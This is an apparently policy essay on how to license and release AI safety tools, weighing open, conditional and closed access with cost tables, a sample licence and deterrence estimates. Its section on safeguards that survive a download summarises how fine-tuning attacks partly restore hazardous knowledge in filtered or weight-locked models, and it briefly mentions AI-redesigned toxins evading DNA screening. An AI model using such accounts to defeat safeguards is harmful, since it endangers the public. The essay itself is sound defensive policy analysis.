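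A company that wants to sell generic baloxavir needs a factory, a supply of ingredients and a regulator's approval. An inspector can close the factory, a supplier can refuse an order and a regulator can keep the tablets out of pharmacies. Even a manufacturer that ignored its licence would face these obstacles with every batch.

Copying a model requires almost none of this. At two bytes per parameter, Llama Guard 4 takes up 24 gigabytes, which an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second can transfer in 32 minutes. The copy works as well as the original and doesn't expire as a tablet does. One copy can serve many people at once, whereas every new patient needs more tablets. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, but the user can rent them.

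Weights are also practically impossible to recall, whereas a drug company can trace faulty tablets by batch number. By April 2026 developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to Google's launch announcement for *Gemma 4*. Many of those downloads are repeats by the same people, but if Google discovered a serious danger in one version, it could not find every copy.

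Google tries to keep some control over its older models through the *Gemma Terms of Use*. If Google ends the agreement because a user broke it, the user must delete every copy of the model and anything derived from it. Google also reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". It could do that on its own cloud service, but it has no obvious way to disable a model on a computer without an internet connection. Meta says it cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models, so it would normally learn of a breach only if the user published something or somebody reported it.

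The greater danger with a filter is that users keep an old version after attackers have learned to get past it. A licence could require larger companies to register for security notices and install important updates within, say, 30 days. A charity might receive the same notices without the deadline.

### Safeguards that survive a download

Because a licence cannot stop a determined misuser, researchers have tried to make the weights less useful for harm. One approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, including some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training these models on up to 300 million tokens of such text,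 over as many as 10,000 steps.

The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge.

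Results for models trained on biological sequences are less encouraging. Other researchers partly restored what Evo 2's developers had filtered out. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with ESM3, a protein design model. Its developers had removed sequences relevant to biosafety from the training data, but testers still got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

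Other methods act on the finished model. Weight locking alters a model's weights so that further training restores less of a restricted ability, while the model behaves normally at first. In tests on open genomic models, it made standard attempts to restore the ability less effective, but attackers who understood the method recovered some of it. Chan and colleagues therefore regard weight locking as a supplement to other controls. Unlearning has lowered models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge while mostly preserving their general abilities, but a low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

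Filtering suits hazards that depend on specialised knowledge. It would do much less against harassment or propaganda, since a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a misleading one. It may not suit safeguard models, because a model probably needs to learn something about weapon instructions to recognise them.

An owner that relies on these methods should state in the licence how it tested them, because "resistant to tampering" is vague on its own. A buyer who knows that a safeguard withstood 300 million tokens of further training, and that nobody tested it with a search tool, can judge whether to add other protections.

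### How licence terms get lost

Developers routinely modify and republish models, so a licence condition has to carry over to each new recipient. Google's terms for its older Gemma models, like BLOOM's licence, require an enforceable contract with each recipient and cover models built to imitate the original. Anyone who passes on a copy must also supply the full agreement, mark any changed files and attach a notice.

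Few developers appear to carry a model's use restrictions over to the licences of their own programs. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They then searched GitHub for programs that used the more popular models, and confirmed that 136,375 repositories used at least one. When a model's licence had AI-specific use restrictions, the program using it had the same type of licence only 0.4% of the time. The figure was 6.7% for licences that ban commercial use and 91.9% for permissive licences such as Apache 2.0.

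A different licence does not always mean a breach. Developers can usually choose any licence for their own code, as long as they pass on the model's terms with the model. Some programs also fetch the model from Hugging Face and never redistribute it. Still, the steep drop from one stage to the next suggests that many developers never consider the model's terms. Most of the conflicts also looked avoidable, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of those it found in applications.

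Even permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence text and a credit, are often missing their documents. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. They looked for the licence files in the 28,724 chains where all three parts had a permissive label.

| | Items checked | Had the full licence text and a copyright notice |
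|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

Where a model had both documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its copyright notice. Large organisations on Hugging Face were no more likely than others to supply the documents. Jewitt and colleagues warn that when the documents are missing, users may have no valid permission and could infringe copyright. That warning applies to weights only if copyright covers them, which is doubtful. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to pass on a long list of safety conditions, since most developers do not attach even a standard page of text.

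*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to drift from commercial terms towards permissive ones as people adapt each other's models, even where the original terms, such as Gemma's, may forbid it. The study suggests that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than they fear a lawsuit.

If four out of five developers passed the licence terms on correctly at each step, only about a third of copies would still have them after five steps (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). GARDP avoids this problem with cefiderocol by reading each of Orchid's supply agreements before Orchid signs. Nobody could review 100,000 variants of a model that way, but Hugging Face could automatically refuse any upload that named a restricted parent model and lacked its licence file. This check wouldn't stop people who hid where their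 model came from.

### Keeping conditions attached to the weights

An owner can avoid much of this loss by giving the weights only to approved users, or by letting people use and adapt the model without being able to read its weights. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the technology enforces | What a licence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed self-hosting: an approved user runs a copy on its own machines | Almost nothing after delivery | Permitted uses, security duties, inspections and deletion |
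| Secure hardware: the user's machine runs weights that the user cannot read | A ban on copying, and expiry if the owner stops renewing the key | Limits on how people use the answers, and rules on when the owner may withhold a key |
| Hosted fine-tuning: the user sends training examples and the host adapts the model | Screening, monitoring and shutdown | Confidentiality, rights to the adapted model, and notice before a shutdown |

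SAGEA's Celer 2.6 is a small example of tiered release. Anyone can download the 5-billion-parameter version. The 10-billion version is available only under a commercial or research licence or through SAGEA's interface, and the 27-billion version only under a licence or through a waiting list. Some approved organisations can run the two larger versions on their own machines. When reviewing applicants, SAGEA may consider the intended use, the risks of the sector, the countries involved, protections against abuse and evidence of human oversight.

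Jha and colleagues describe this as control in proportion to capability. But the largest Celer model has the same number of parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model, which anyone can download, so restricting it probably does more for SAGEA's business than for public safety. SAGEA expects licensees to report misuse, control who logs in and keep records, but the technical card mentions no right to inspect licensees and no procedure for ending a licence. The individual contracts may provide for both.

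Celer also shows how license terms can get lost. SAGEA built it on another developer's open-weight model and has not disclosed which one. If that model came with use restrictions, SAGEA might have to pass them on, and its customers cannot tell whether it has. A pool should require every owner to name the models and datasets behind a tool before accepting it.

Under licensed self-hosting, the owner relies almost entirely on the contract to control how the weights are used. This arrangement suits a specialised filter that a government laboratory has to run on computers with no outside connection. The contract can name the machines, ban further sharing and let the owner inspect the laboratory. The main practical advantage over open release is that the owner knows who has a copy.

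Secure hardware gives the owner more control. The owner encrypts the weights, and a secure enclave on the user's machine receives the key only after proving that it runs approved software. The user can then ask the model questions but cannot read or copy its weights. The owner could issue keys that expire every month, so that permission, like a supply of medicine, would need regular renewal. This protection is imperfect, since researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted secrets from some of them. It also doesn't stop a user from asking an intact model for something harmful, though a licence can forbid that and require the user to keep logs. The licence should also list the grounds for refusing a new key, so that the owner can't refuse keys to punish its critics.

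The owner depends least on a contract under hosted fine-tuning, because it can reject harmful training examples, test the adapted model before anyone uses it and shut it down afterwards. Testing matters even when the customer is honest, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The customer, however, needs legal protection. The Kenyan charity would have to upload private messages about self-harm, so it would want a promise that the host would delete them and not train other models on them. It would also need several months' notice before the host retired the model, and a copy of its training examples so that it could start again elsewhere.

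For a small self-harm filter, hosting or secure hardware is more trouble than it is worth. The charity would be better off with an openly licensed model that it could keep. Hosting or secure hardware makes more sense for a filter built from a powerful unreleased model, or for a general model whose abilities go well beyond those of models people can already download.

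## A sample licence compared with open and closed release

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier funding example, which wrote 200 biology tasks for an AI agent, wants other organisations to use them. Some tasks are hazardous, so it won't publish the full set, and it has no staff to vet applicants. It could license the tasks to a non-profit intermediary, which would vet applicants, host the test and grant sublicences.

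Microsoft set up a smaller arrangement of this kind with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. It gives tiered access to data and code from one study, in which AI tools were used to redesign dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that the checks on DNA orders missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists apply to IBBIS, and a committee of experts reviews who they are and what they plan to do. Approved users sign an agreement whose terms depend on how hazardous the material is. Material can be declassified when the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Users receive the data itself, whereas the laboratory's intermediary would keep the hazardous tasks on its own computers.

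### Terms of the sample licence

| Clause | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Owner's grant | The laboratory lets the intermediary host the tasks and sublicense them for ten years, for testing AI models and their safeguards. The laboratory keeps ownership and can sell the test elsewhere. |
| Eligibility | An organisation describes its project and names the people involved and a supervisor who answers for them. Independent researchers need a sponsoring institution. |
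| Risk tiers | Tier 1: anyone can download the method and the harmless tasks. Tier 2: approved organisations can run the hazardous tasks and receive scores. Tier 3: named people can also read those tasks and their answers. |
| Fees | AI companies pay according to their revenue. Universities, non-profits and laboratories in poorer countries pay nothing. |
| Computing environment | Hazardous tasks stay on the intermediary's computers, except when it sends them to a model under test. Users can take out only scores and short summaries, up to a fixed file size. |
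| Logs | The intermediary records every run and every task that someone opens, and keeps the records for ten years. |
| Flow-down terms | Contractors and partners sign the same terms directly with the intermediary before they get access. |
| Incident reporting | Users report a suspected leak within 24 hours. Nobody loses access over an honest mistake that they report on time. |
| Suspension | The intermediary can suspend a user immediately for 14 days if it suspects a leak or misuse. For lesser breaches, the user has 90 days to fix the problem. |
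| Appeal | An independent panel decides within 20 working days. It sees all the evidence, including anything the applicant may not see. |
| Emergency | A declared emergency automatically widens access for 60 days. |
| Closure | If the intermediary closes, a successor named in the licence takes over. |

The ten-year records and the 90 days for repairs come from GARDP's cefiderocol contract with Orchid. That contract ends automatically if Shionogi ends its own licence to GARDP, and Orchid would then have to seek a new agreement with Shionogi. A similar rule in the sample licence could stop a university's study halfway through, so users should have six months to finish their work if the laboratory's grant ends.

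The intermediary also has to assign each task to a tier. For AI systems, Toh and Jain suggest a cautious rule: use the highest tier that any single criterion indicates. For example, a task might require little biological knowledge but let the agent control a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues rate automated experiments as high-risk because the danger grows with how much a system can do on its own, so this task would count as hazardous despite its simple biology.

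Logs help only if someone looks for suspicious patterns. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a user who downloads an unusual amount of data a week before leaving a job. They also suggest planting decoys, false records that no honest project would need. The intermediary could add a few decoy tasks that never appear in a normal test and investigate anyone who opens them.

### Delay and gatekeeping

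Some organisations vet users much faster than others. CAIS & SecureBio tell applicants for their collection of hazardous papers to send an email if they haven't received it within 24 hours. Biohub, which offers AI models for biology, may take up to 30 days to review a researcher's application to work with restricted keywords and genetic sequences, according to its *Request for Research Access*. The NIH committees that screen requests for human genetic data can take months. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some of these committees' decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block certain kinds of research. They recommend guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body.

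Under the sample licence, the intermediary would have five working days to decide a tier 2 application and 15 for a tier 3 application. If it missed the deadline, the application would go straight to the appeal panel. Automatic approval would be simpler but could give a malicious applicant access during a busy month.

A gatekeeper can meet its deadlines and still refuse the wrong people. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi on AI tools for pandemic preparedness wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user to reflect local circumstances. According to Carter and Olsen, they also wanted representative and transparent bodies to oversee those decisions. The appeal panel should therefore include people from several regions, and the intermediary should publish its refusal rates by region and type of applicant. The laboratory could object to an applicant on security grounds but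 would have no vote.

### The emergency clause

The emergency clause in Roche's baloxavir licence only starts negotiations. The sample licence sets both the trigger and the resulting change in access in advance, so access widens without further agreement.

The licence would have two triggers. The first is a WHO declaration of a public health emergency of international concern, since laboratories would then want to know quickly which AI models give sound advice about the pathogen. The second is an AI incident, such as the discovery that a popular model gives dangerous help with viruses. No global body declares AI emergencies, so the licence would list five national AI institutes and require a declaration from any two of them.

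Within 24 hours of a declaration:

- vetted staff at every tier 2 organisation could read the hazardous tasks and answers
- organisations on a reserve list could run those tasks
- fees and limits on the number of runs would stop

The reserve list would consist of organisations, such as public health institutes, that had passed the checks but had no current project. If 40 organisations already had tier 2 access and 60 were on the list, a declaration on Friday evening would let 100 organisations run the tasks by Saturday evening. Extra baloxavir tablets do little harm in an epidemic, but every extra reader of a hazardous test makes a leak more likely. The clause therefore admits only people the intermediary has already checked, and the files still stay on the intermediary's computers.

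The wider access would end after 60 days unless the appeal panel renewed it. Without that limit, it could become permanent in practice, since emergencies can last for years. The WHO's Covid-19 emergency lasted more than three. The laboratory could ask the panel to withhold a particular task but could not delay access to the other tasks.

### Who pays

Suppose the scheme costs $2 million a year:

| Spending | | Income | |
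|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $800,000 | Eight AI companies, at $150,000 on average | $1,200,000 |
| Secure computing | $400,000 | Two governments, at $200,000 each | $400,000 |
| New tasks from the laboratory | $300,000 | Endowment | $400,000 |
| Security audits and insurance | $250,000 | | |
| Lawyers and the appeal panel | $250,000 | | |

On average, each company would supply 7.5% of the budget, so the intermediary could survive if one left over a bad score. Fees would be fixed for several years for the same reason. The endowment would need to be about $10 million if it paid out 4% a year. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run its scheme permanently, which protects the scheme from annual budget cuts. A single donor may be hard to find for a larger scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the government pay to build secure research platforms and that users' fees help to run them.

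### Why a company would join or refuse

A company that owns a test gives up little by licensing it, since few companies make much money from safety tests. The participation condition that kept drug companies out of the WHO's Covid-19 pool is therefore easier to meet. Licensing can also help a company's researchers publish. Carter and Butchello note that most scientific journals require authors to make their data and tools openly available, but the journal *Science* accepted the tiered access that Microsoft arranged through IBBIS.

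A company that wants its own models tested has more to lose. Suppose it spends $600,000 a year on an in-house biology test. Under the licence it would pay a $150,000 fee and spend $100,000 on staff, saving $350,000, and outsiders would be more likely to believe the result. But if there is a 5% chance that it would lose $20 million in sales because of a bad published score, the expected loss is $1 million, and it would do better to refuse. It would probably join if a government that spent $30 million a year on the company's models began to require a score from the licensed test.

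Companies that expect bad scores have the most reason to stay out, so the members' average could make the whole industry look safer than it is. The intermediary could partly correct this by testing open-weight models, which it can do without the developers' cooperation.

Members might also advertise a good score as proof that a model is safe, but a model that fails all 200 tasks could still help with a biological method the tasks don't cover. The licence should require members to state what the test covered and forbid them to call a model "certified".

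### Comparing the three options

The value of each release option can be estimated as:

Net value = benefit − (probability of misuse × harm) − running cost

The figures below are invented and, except for the probabilities, are in the same arbitrary units. *H* is the harm that misuse would cause.

| | Open | Conditional | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Probability of added misuse | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
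| Running cost | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Net value | 100 − 0.10*H* | 65 − 0.03*H* | 20 − 0.01*H* |
| Net value if *H* = 200 | **80** | 59 | 18 |
| Net value if *H* = 1,000 | 0 | **35** | 10 |
| Net value if *H* = 3,000 | −200 | −25 | **−10** |

Closed release still carries some risk because a thief or an employee could take the files.

Conditional access is better than open release when 65 − 0.03*H* > 100 − 0.10*H*, which is true when *H* is above 500. It is better than closed release when 65 − 0.03*H* > 20 − 0.01*H*, which is true when *H* is below 2,250. Conditional access is therefore the best of the three options when harm is between 500 and 2,250. Above about 2,167, however, all three have a negative value, and the laboratory would do better not to write the test.

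### Counting only added misuse

The probabilities should include only misuse that the release makes possible. Suppose there is a 12% chance that someone will cause a certain harm with existing tools, and a 22% chance if the laboratory publishes its tasks. The probability for open release is then the difference, 0.10. If a similar test were already public, publishing this one might raise the chance only from 22% to 23%, and the probability would be 0.01. The benefit would also be smaller, because testers could already use the other test.

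Risk researchers use the same approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then asks experts how much AI would add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose danger threshold counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and criticises it for not saying how much extra help would cross the threshold. An intermediary would need to set a figure, because without one its staff could justify almost any decision.

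For many biological tools, the existing risk is substantial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Restricting another tool of the same kind would achieve little. The intermediary should review its estimates every year and move a task to a lower tier once equivalent material is public.

### How leaks change the result

If users leak the tasks so often that the probability of misuse under the licence rises from 0.03 to 0.08, the net value of conditional access becomes 65 − 0.08*H*. It is then better than open release only if *H* is above 1,750, and better than closed release only if *H* is below about 643. No level of harm meets both conditions, so open release is best up to an *H* of about 889 and closed release is best above that. With the other figures unchanged, conditional access is not the best option at any level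 of harm once its probability of misuse reaches about 0.061.

Leaks on this scale are a realistic worry. UK Biobank holds genetic and health data from 500,000 volunteers, and researchers sign a contract that forbids them to pass it on. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and contributed to over 18,000 papers, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. In April 2026 UK Biobank found that data it had supplied to three academic institutions was listed for sale on a Chinese website. It called this a serious breach of its agreement with the institutions (UK Biobank, 2026). The website's owner, Alibaba, removed the listings before anyone bought the data, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

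Other researchers had leaked data by accident. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub in the second half of 2025, asking it to remove files. It also reports that the April breach came to light only because the sellers advertised openly. A more discreet seller might never have been caught, so an intermediary can't assume that no data has leaked just because it hasn't found any leaks.

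The breach also hurt researchers who had done nothing wrong, because UK Biobank paused everyone's access while it investigated (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026). It also strictly limited the size of files that users can export from its platform and began checking exports daily (IntelliNews, *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed on Chinese consumer*). In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in phases, with closer checks on researchers and their institutions. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draw the lesson that oversight has to continue after an applicant gets access.

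The sample licence includes export limits and monitoring from the start. It should also be easier to enforce, because most testers need only a score, while a geneticist has to work with a large amount of data.

Slow or unfair vetting can also undermine the case for a licence. If refusals and delays cut the benefit of conditional access from 70 to 40, conditional access is again not the best option at any level of harm, even with the original misuse probability of 0.03. The running cost matters much less, since it could rise from 5 to about 32 before the same thing happened. The intermediary should therefore be willing to spend more on faster reviews and better security.

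### When penalties deter

A penalty deters someone who weighs up the consequences only if:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

The following figures are also invented.

| Breach | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university shares the tasks with an unapproved partner | $20,000 | 5% | $1 million in lost access and grants | $50,000 | Yes |
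| A company secretly trains its model on the tasks | $5 million | 10% | $60 million in lost contracts | $6 million | Yes |
| An employee with no savings sells the tasks | $50,000 | 100% | $10,000, all that a court could collect | $10,000 | No |

The university and the company both have something valuable to lose, but the company's expected penalty only narrowly exceeds what it would gain by cheating. If its chance of getting caught fell to 8%, the expected penalty would be $4.8 million and cheating would be profitable. The intermediary could raise the chance of detection with held-back tasks and marked copies, or persuade more customers to require an honest score.

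Better detection would not deter the employee, who would gain $40,000 even if caught every time. Criminal law might add a stronger threat, but it would do little to deter someone who planned to use the tasks in an attack and expected to die or go to prison. For such people, the intermediary has to rely on precautions it takes before a breach. It can check applicants, ask their institutions to vouch for them, show each person only the tasks they need and keep the files on its own computers. The last two measures matter most for an insider with a clean record, who would pass the other checks.

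The institutions in the UK Biobank case also had a lot to lose, but the breach still happened, perhaps because the seller hoped to keep the money while the institution bore most of the penalty. A licence should therefore penalise both. The institution would lose access if it had failed to supervise its staff, and the person responsible would be banned even after moving to another employer.

The sample licence protects people who report their mistakes promptly. Penalties can't prevent accidents, and harsh penalties encourage people to hide them. A student who uploads a task by mistake should have every reason to report it within the hour, while the intermediary can still get the file removed.

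### The best option for each tool

The table uses the same invented benefits and costs for all three kinds of tool, changing only the harm and how often conditional access leads to misuse. In reality the benefits would differ too.

| Tool | Harm | Misuse probability if conditional | Open | Conditional | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: method and harmless tasks | 100 | 0.03 | **90** | 62 | 19 |
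| Evaluation: hazardous tasks on a secure host | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0 | **35** | 10 |
| Interpretability software for public models | 50 | 0.03 | **95** | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Access to a closed model's internals through a host | 800 | 0.03 | 20 | **41** | 12 |
| Small safety filter | 100 | 0.03 | **90** | 62 | 19 |
| Powerful general model, hosted | 1,500 | 0.03 | −50 | **20** | 5 |
| Powerful general model, licensed for download | 1,500 | 0.08 | −50 | −55 | **5** |

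The sample licence suits the hazardous tasks in dangerous-capability evaluations, as long as the host is secure and decides quickly. The laboratory can publish the other tasks. A few tasks might be so dangerous that the laboratory should keep them to itself or never write them. Tools designed for defence can fall into this group. Chan and colleagues rate software that predicts biosecurity risks as a moderate to high risk, because someone could use it in reverse to identify hazards.

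On these figures, the better option for interpretability is to release the software openly and license experiments on closed models. If a host let researchers copy the weights, the probability of misuse could approach 0.08, and keeping the model closed would then be better.

The weights of a small safety-tuned filter should be open unless users could recover the abilities of a powerful unreleased model from them. Hosted access is best for a powerful safety-tuned general model if its abilities go well beyond those of public models. Offering that model as a licensed download could be worse than keeping it closed. Once models of similar ability are public, releasing this one adds little misuse, so open release may become the best option.
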